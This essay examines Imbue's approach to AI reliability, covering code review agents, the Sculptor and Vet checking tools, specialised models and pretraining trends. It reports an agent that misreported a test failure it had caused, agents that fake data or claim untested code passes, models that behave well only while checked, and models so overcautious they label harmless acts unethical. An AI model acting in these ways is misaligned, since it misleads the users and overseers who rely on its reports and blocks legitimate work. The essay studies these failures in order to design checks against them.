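An obvious remedy is to add an AI reviewer, which Imbue tested in *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026). One agent wrote code, a second reviewed it and a third fixed the problems the reviewer found. The average test score didn't change significantly. The reviewer found real faults that the tests had missed, such as a program that repeated its setup every time someone asked for its version number. But it also raised issues with 8 of 15 changes that already passed every test, mostly asking for more tests, and one of those changes then broke.

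In one case, the reviewer asked only for tests of a corrected colour calculation. The fixing agent, a weaker model, wrote them but also changed the rounding. When a test then failed, the agent reported that the failure was unrelated to its work. Such mistakes became less likely when the agent was allowed to skip issues it wasn't confident about. The simple calculation doesn't account for these mistakes because it assumes that checking never turns a right answer into a wrong one.

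### What Albrecht built from this

Albrecht's 2025 talk starts with an agent reporting that it has added 59 lines of code. The user can read every line or merge the change and hope it works. Imbue intended its coding product, Sculptor, to offer a third choice, in which another AI system looks for problems as soon as the code appears.

Albrecht would prevent some mistakes before the agent writes any code. The agent should first research how others have solved the problem, then plan under instructions not to write code. Written specifications help because the agent may not have seen the emails where the team made its decisions. A strict style guide rules out whole classes of error. Imbue's guide, for instance, discourages data that can change after the program creates it, because two parts of a program might change it at once.

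To catch the remaining mistakes, he combines three kinds of check:

- Linters are programs that scan code for likely errors without running it. Most projects already have many linter warnings, so Sculptor records which ones existed before the agent started and looks for new ones.
- Tests have become cheap because agents can write them. Albrecht suggests generating hundreds or thousands of unusual inputs and asking a model whether any of the results look weird. He also recommends testing what a user would see, such as whether an item appears in the shopping cart after a click.
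- A language model can look for things the other tools miss, such as a requirement that nobody implemented or a task that doesn't make sense.

For code that already works, Albrecht suggests having an agent write many tests and throwing out those that fail. The remaining tests protect the program's current behaviour from later changes, but they can't reveal an existing bug, because any test that exposed it would have failed and been thrown out. Asking a model what looks weird also brings back the problem of a model that always answers yes. Albrecht said that a weird-looking result will often be a bug, but he gave no figures.

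Imbue's *Sculptor* changed after the talk. The early preview let users write checks in plain English, such as "make sure error messages are informative", while the later version on GitHub centres on running several agents side by side. Its bug-fixing command asks the user questions, writes tests that fail because of the bug, and then changes the code until they pass. These tests are better evidence than tests chosen because they already passed. Another command asks the user questions to produce a specification, which deals with some of the underspecification Albrecht had complained about.

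Vet took over much of the checking. In *Vet*, Laack describes agents that quietly insert fake data when they get stuck, or say the tests pass without having run them. Vet reads the user's conversation with the agent and compares the work with the request, so it can detect failures that a test suite can't. The tool also scores its confidence in each finding to reduce false alarms, according to Imbue's *Vet*.

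### Trust as engineering

Albrecht thinks trust in AI comes mostly from checks like these. When asked on Practical AI how developers could build trust into training, he agreed that training can help but said "by far the largest place" to focus is after training. People decide whether to trust someone with a credit card by watching how they use it, rather than by looking at their schooling. Similarly, he wants a "totally separate" system to predict whether an agent's next action could be dangerous or unwanted.

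The arithmetic supports checking, but not such a strong preference for it. In the earlier example, ten steps succeed 78 percent of the time. A checker that misses half as many errors would raise that to 88 percent, while an agent that makes half as many would raise it to 90 percent. It is also hard to keep the checker independent of the agent, since two language models trained on similar text can miss the same errors. And the check has to come before any action that can't be undone, such as paying a bill.

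He takes the same view of safety. In its 2023 announcement, Imbue called safety largely a result of "high quality engineering, understanding, and regulation", and Albrecht described his approach as practical engineering. His example was Imbue's analysis of thousands of public comments on AI policy sent to the US Department of Commerce. Language models answered set questions about every comment, people answered the same questions about a smaller sample, and Imbue compared the answers to look for errors and bias. On regulation, he preferred measurement and specific protections, for instance against cyberattacks, to a big new agency.

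This approach works best on failures that someone can see and count. It helps less with a model that behaves well only while being checked, which is one reason training also matters.

### What a perfect checker makes possible

The best case for checked reasoning comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported in *Alpöge/Claude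 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that outside computer checks had also confirmed a shorter, 76,000-line version.

Careful reasoning alone could hardly produce an argument that long. A system that got each line right 99.9999 percent of the time would still make about 17 mistakes in 17 million lines, and any one of them could ruin the proof. Lean rejects every invalid step, so the AI can try many ideas, and a wrong one only wastes time. Albrecht's argument is strongest here, because a system that often makes mistakes can still produce an error-free result.

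Lean can't check whether a formal statement is the one people care about. This is a small problem for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement is short and mathematicians have agreed on it for generations. Most work has no such statement. For example, nobody can write down in advance exactly what would count as a good complaint to a shop about a kettle. The real test is whether the shop pays, which may take weeks to find out, and there may be only one attempt.

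Research that uses code can have the same difficulty. Imbue (2026) describes models that ran an experiment and decided that the plot clearly supported their hypothesis. When people looked at the plot, it didn't support the hypothesis at all, or it showed a problem with the experiment, such as too little training to justify any conclusion. The code had run without trouble, but the models misjudged what the result meant.

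## Is it better to train models for agents than to scale up chat assistants?

Besides catching errors after a model made them, Albrecht also wanted models that made fewer of the errors that matter to agents. In 2023 he thought a small company could build such models by training for that purpose instead of competing on size. Imbue tried this in 2024 with a 70-billion-parameter model. In 2026 its main product ran on Claude, a general model from Anthropic.

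### How agents differ from chat assistants

People have to copy out a chat assistant's text and act on it themselves. This is a nuisance, but it is also a safeguard, because someone complaining to a shop about a broken kettle reads the complaint before the shop does. An agent removes both. Albrecht therefore compares agents with animals rather than with search engines. He told Practical AI that a dog gets across the road safely more than 90 percent of the time. Living agents are cautious by default, and he thought language models lacked that kind of common sense.

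An agent also has more time. If a chat reply has to arrive within ten seconds, an agent that works for eight hours overnight has almost 3,000 times as long to think, try things and check them.

Another problem with chat assistants is that they look able to do anything, because the text box accepts any request. Their confident replies strengthen that impression, as does a single lucky success. Albrecht agreed with his hosts that the agents that worked in 2024 mostly came from people who knew one field well and limited the system to it. The developers of an agent that handles only returns can list most of the ways a return goes wrong, which nobody can do for an assistant that accepts any request.

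### Why he wants the user involved

Albrecht objects to full automation partly because one of his own prototypes generated a lot of code, which he soon found annoying to review. When a tool delivers a finished change of several hundred lines and a few are wrong, the user has to hunt for the mistakes. He would prefer a tool that lists its assumptions, with a confidence level for each, and prompts the user to keep or change them. He liked GitHub's Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, because its suggestions were short.

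In the kettle case, an agent might report that it assumed the owner wanted a refund and that it found two order numbers and picked the later one. The owner could correct either point in seconds.

He also told Practical AI that full automation is "disempowering" and usually makes a worse product, since people work out what they want as they go. He made a similar point to VentureBeat in 2023, saying, "The user is the one who's in control." In a January 2025 talk that Imbue summarised, he extended this to people who don't program. He hoped for a "personal computer" renaissance in which scientists and others would make their own software, and he wanted clearer standards so that people could own and control their AI tools.

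This preference is hard to reconcile with the agent that works overnight. If a question comes up while the user is asleep, the agent can either wait for an answer or risk working all night on the wrong task. Sculptor eases this problem by asking some of its questions before the agent starts a long stretch of work. Running several agents at once also gives the user more to review. In the Hacker News discussion that Albrecht started as thejash, one tester described cooking dinner while Sculptor built features, but said reviewing the code took up the time saved on writing it. Another commenter doubted that managing several agents would save any time.

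How closely people should supervise an agent also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose reviewing a result takes ten minutes, always catches a mistake, and saves two hours of repair when it does. Reviewing then saves time overall only if the agent is wrong more than one time in twelve. So better agents weaken the case for constant supervision of low-stakes, reversible work, but not when a payment can't be reversed or the user hasn't yet decided what to ask for.

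### Smaller, specialised models

Albrecht called his approach "full stack", meaning that Imbue would do everything from setting up the hardware to designing the interface, and adjust each part to suit the others. Imbue could choose training data that resembled the tasks the product would handle, and use reinforcement learning to reward what users cared about. The interface could highlight where that model tended to fail.

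Albrecht was willing to go quite far in simplifying the model's job instead of making the model bigger. When a host of Practical AI complained that models wrote much better Python than Rust, he suggested that perhaps they should write only Python. A converter could translate the result, and everyone could use the same versions of the operating system and libraries.

His main example of a specialised model was DeepSeek Coder, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He said, without giving scores, that it significantly outperformed Llama, Meta's general model, at the same size and even beat much larger models. He said this was because DeepSeek Coder had trained on a great deal of code, while code was a small part of a general model's training data. He also pointed out that a larger model takes longer to run. The extra time matters more for agents than for chat, since an agent may call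 the model a thousand times during one task.

He applied the same reasoning to budgets, telling The Cognitive Revolution that if he had a billion dollars for one training run, he would rather spend $10 million and find the remaining performance elsewhere. He based this on a curve in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report that showed prediction error falling as training computation rose. By his reading, a model with a hundredth of the computation had "only lost a tiny bit in performance". Better fine-tuning or a better way of breaking down questions might more than make up the difference. He said Imbue's fine-tuned versions of Llama already beat GPT-4 on many tasks.

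The weak point in the argument is the word "tiny". Researchers measure prediction error as loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct text. For a question with one right answer, the loss works out as follows.

| Probability given to the right answer | Loss |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.105 |
| 99% | 0.010 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 |

Raising the success rate per step from 99 to 99.9 percent lowers the loss by less than 0.01, which would barely show on most charts, but it raises an agent's chance of completing a hundred steps from 37 to 90 percent. Albrecht made a similar point when he argued that abilities that seem to appear suddenly have often been improving steadily on a logarithmic scale. The GPT-4 curve averages over text that nobody could predict perfectly, so it doesn't convert into a success rate per step, and a small gap on the curve isn't evidence that an agent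 would do only slightly worse.

### CARBS and the 70-billion-parameter model

A training run has many settings, such as the number of layers in the network and the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes after each batch of data. Good settings for a small model are often bad for a large one, and Imbue couldn't afford to train twenty large models to find good settings.

Its answer was CARBS (cost-aware Pareto region Bayesian search; Fetterman, 2023). CARBS starts from settings that work and predicts how well nearby settings will perform and how much compute they will use. It tries a promising combination, updates its predictions with the result, and repeats this hundreds of times. This produces the best known settings for each amount of compute, from which researchers can extrapolate to larger models. Fetterman reported that CARBS reproduced DeepMind's Chinchilla result on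 how training data should grow with model size, and found similar laws for the other settings.

Most such searches aim for the lowest loss on ordinary text. Albrecht told Latent Space that Imbue instead measured the loss on the right answers to multiple-choice questions. Imbue could use the same measure whatever the training data, so CARBS could also choose the mix of code and web text. The team then trained one 14-billion-parameter model as a check, and its result matched the trend's prediction. The 70-billion-parameter run worked on the first attempt.

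Albrecht said that several apparent improvements from changing the data mostly disappeared once CARBS had tuned the other settings properly. Frankle, the Databricks scientist on the same podcast, had gotten better results by changing the data mix partway through training, especially for models meant for one field.

Imbue announced the model in June 2024. It was smaller than the models of more than 100 billion parameters that the company had planned in 2023. Imbue trained it on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token by a common rule of thumb, so this model would have taken about 8 × 10²³ operations, roughly a twelfth of the 10²⁵ that the host of The Cognitive Revolution had assumed for GPT-4.

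Imbue tested the model on its cleaned question sets and on new questions about code. Besides ANLI and ETHICS, the sets included HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene, and RACE, which tests reading comprehension.

| Model | Training data | Preparation for the test | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | More than 14 trillion tokens | Fine-tuned on these benchmarks | Slightly ahead of Imbue |
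| Imbue 70B | 2 trillion tokens | Fine-tuned on these benchmarks | Ahead of GPT-4o |
| GPT-4o | Not disclosed | None | Behind Imbue |

The announcement ranks the models in words and shows their accuracies in a chart. The chart's axis starts at 50 percent, which makes the gaps look larger than they are.

The win over GPT-4o doesn't show much, because Imbue's model had been trained on these kinds of question, while GPT-4o had to answer without examples or step-by-step reasoning. Imbue acknowledged that GPT-4o could score higher under other conditions. Training can also fix problems that have little to do with reasoning. Albrecht mentioned that some recent models did badly on ETHICS because their developers had made them so wary of bad behaviour that they called harmless acts unethical. A model fine-tuned on ETHICS would learn which acts the dataset labels unethical.

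Llama 3 makes a fairer comparison, since Imbue fine-tuned both models. Imbue's model came close to it with less than a seventh of the data, a respectable result that supports Albrecht's view that the amount of data isn't all that matters. But the near-perfect scores on several of the cleaned sets leave little room for a difference to appear. The tests also only required the model to answer questions, as chat assistants do, and not to act, although Imbue had argued that agents need something chat assistants lack.

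### From training models to building tools

Imbue never released the model. When a commenter asked in 2025 whether Sculptor was a change of direction, Albrecht replied that the company had focused more on coding agents and less on training models from scratch "because there were so many good open source models released since then". He added that Imbue had still trained some of its own models and hoped to say more about them later.

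Sculptor, Imbue's main product, doesn't use the company's own models. In late 2025, Imbue's *Models* listed Anthropic's Claude models and, in a test version, OpenAI's Codex. By November 2026, Imbue offered five Claude models as standard, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.8, and an experimental setting that opened Sculptor to other providers. AI Engineer describes Imbue's other recent products as tools too, including one for planning software and one for managing agents' passwords and keys. Imbue may still train models internally, but it has announced no large successor to its 2024 model.

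Albrecht described the company's next change in an essay for Imbue, *A more radical Imbue*. In early 2025, he wrote, new models and products appeared so quickly that ideas a few months old looked obsolete. He and Qiu worried that a research company might never release anything people used. The team worked late nights to release Sculptor that autumn, though it still had bugs, and it drew more attention than they expected. Some people kept using it week after week. The team then spent weeks fixing it and raced to match competitors' features.

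Over the winter holidays, both founders separately concluded that Imbue had gone wrong by behaving like an ordinary startup. At the start of 2026 Albrecht told the staff that they would propose smaller, open projects, each with one person free to make every decision about it. His stated reasons were mostly cultural, such as giving employees the control over their work that Imbue wants its users to have. He also thought AI tools had made small projects much quicker to ship.

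Albrecht doesn't present the reorganisation as a verdict on the 70-billion-parameter model, and his earlier remark about open models explains it better. If other companies give away good pretrained models, a small company can hardly justify spending even $10 million on a training run and does better to look for all its gains elsewhere. Imbue has gone further in this direction than his budget advice did.

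Relying on Claude means giving up some of the user control that Albrecht cares about. Sculptor is open source and runs on the user's own computer, but its standard setup requires a Claude plan, and Anthropic decides which Claude models to offer and on what terms. Albrecht wrote on Hacker News that he eventually wants the whole system to be open, including the language model.

### General models trained for agent work

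The large laboratories adopted much of what Albrecht had recommended but kept building large models. The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* covers an interview in which Dubois, who works on post-training, attributed the sudden usefulness of AI tools to lower error rates at each step and to reinforcement learning on real-world work. His explanation closely resembles Albrecht's argument about reliability, applied to a general model. Microsoft AI (2026) likewise combined scaled-up pretraining with many thousands of steps of reinforcement learning to build MAI-Thinking-1, a model for science, mathematics and coding.

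Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities began to improve faster around the time developers adopted more reinforcement learning and inference-time compute. These changes came within a few months of each other, so the data can't separate their effects. One test, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hadn't focused on such conditions. If so, models improve most at the kind of work they are trained on, as Albrecht had concluded from DeepSeek Coder.

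A coding model has even led a general ranking. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 156.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, when it came out in February 2026. Epoch AI put the previous leader, GPT-5.2 Pro, at 155.1. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, but the coding model was at least level with the best general models until GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 a month later. This is awkward support for Albrecht's strategy, though, because GPT-5.3 Codex came from one of the laboratories that spend the most on scale.

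Cursor, which makes a popular code editor, is closer to the company he had in mind. It used to rely on other firms' models and now trains its own, Composer 2, for long coding tasks. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor compared a model to a storage drive that holds a limited number of bits. A company that sells only coding tools has good reason to use those bits for coding. So specialisation is still viable for a smaller company, at least one with a widely used product.

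### Does pretraining still matter?

Albrecht's budget advice assumed that the largest pretraining runs would add little. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues almost the opposite in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), saying that the techniques developers use mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. To support this, OpenAI published the loss of its pretrained models on a fixed set of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Users found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 very different even though their losses differed by only 8 percent, which is a reason to doubt that small differences in loss matter little.

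In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, a drop as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 takes about six months. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) concluded from the same data that pretraining has not levelled off.

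The timing supports Albrecht more than the headline does. For the two years after he gave his advice, OpenAI's pretraining loss fell slowly, and some of the most visible progress came from teaching models such as o1 to reason for longer. The steep part of the curve begins only in 2026 and is based on a small number of models from one company, tested on that company's code.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a falling loss curve for the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but noted that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns to write code and solve science problems.

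In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much this later work contributes. He looked at how fast the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of reasoning models that anyone can download rose when the loss of the underlying pretrained model stayed the same. These scores rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. The result was similar whether he measured loss on code or on web text, but he wasn't sure it would hold for the leading closed models.

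If the estimate is roughly right, Albrecht was correct that a large share of progress can come from outside pretraining, but wrong to treat pretraining's share as tiny. A small company can still benefit from both by starting with a model that someone else paid to pretrain.
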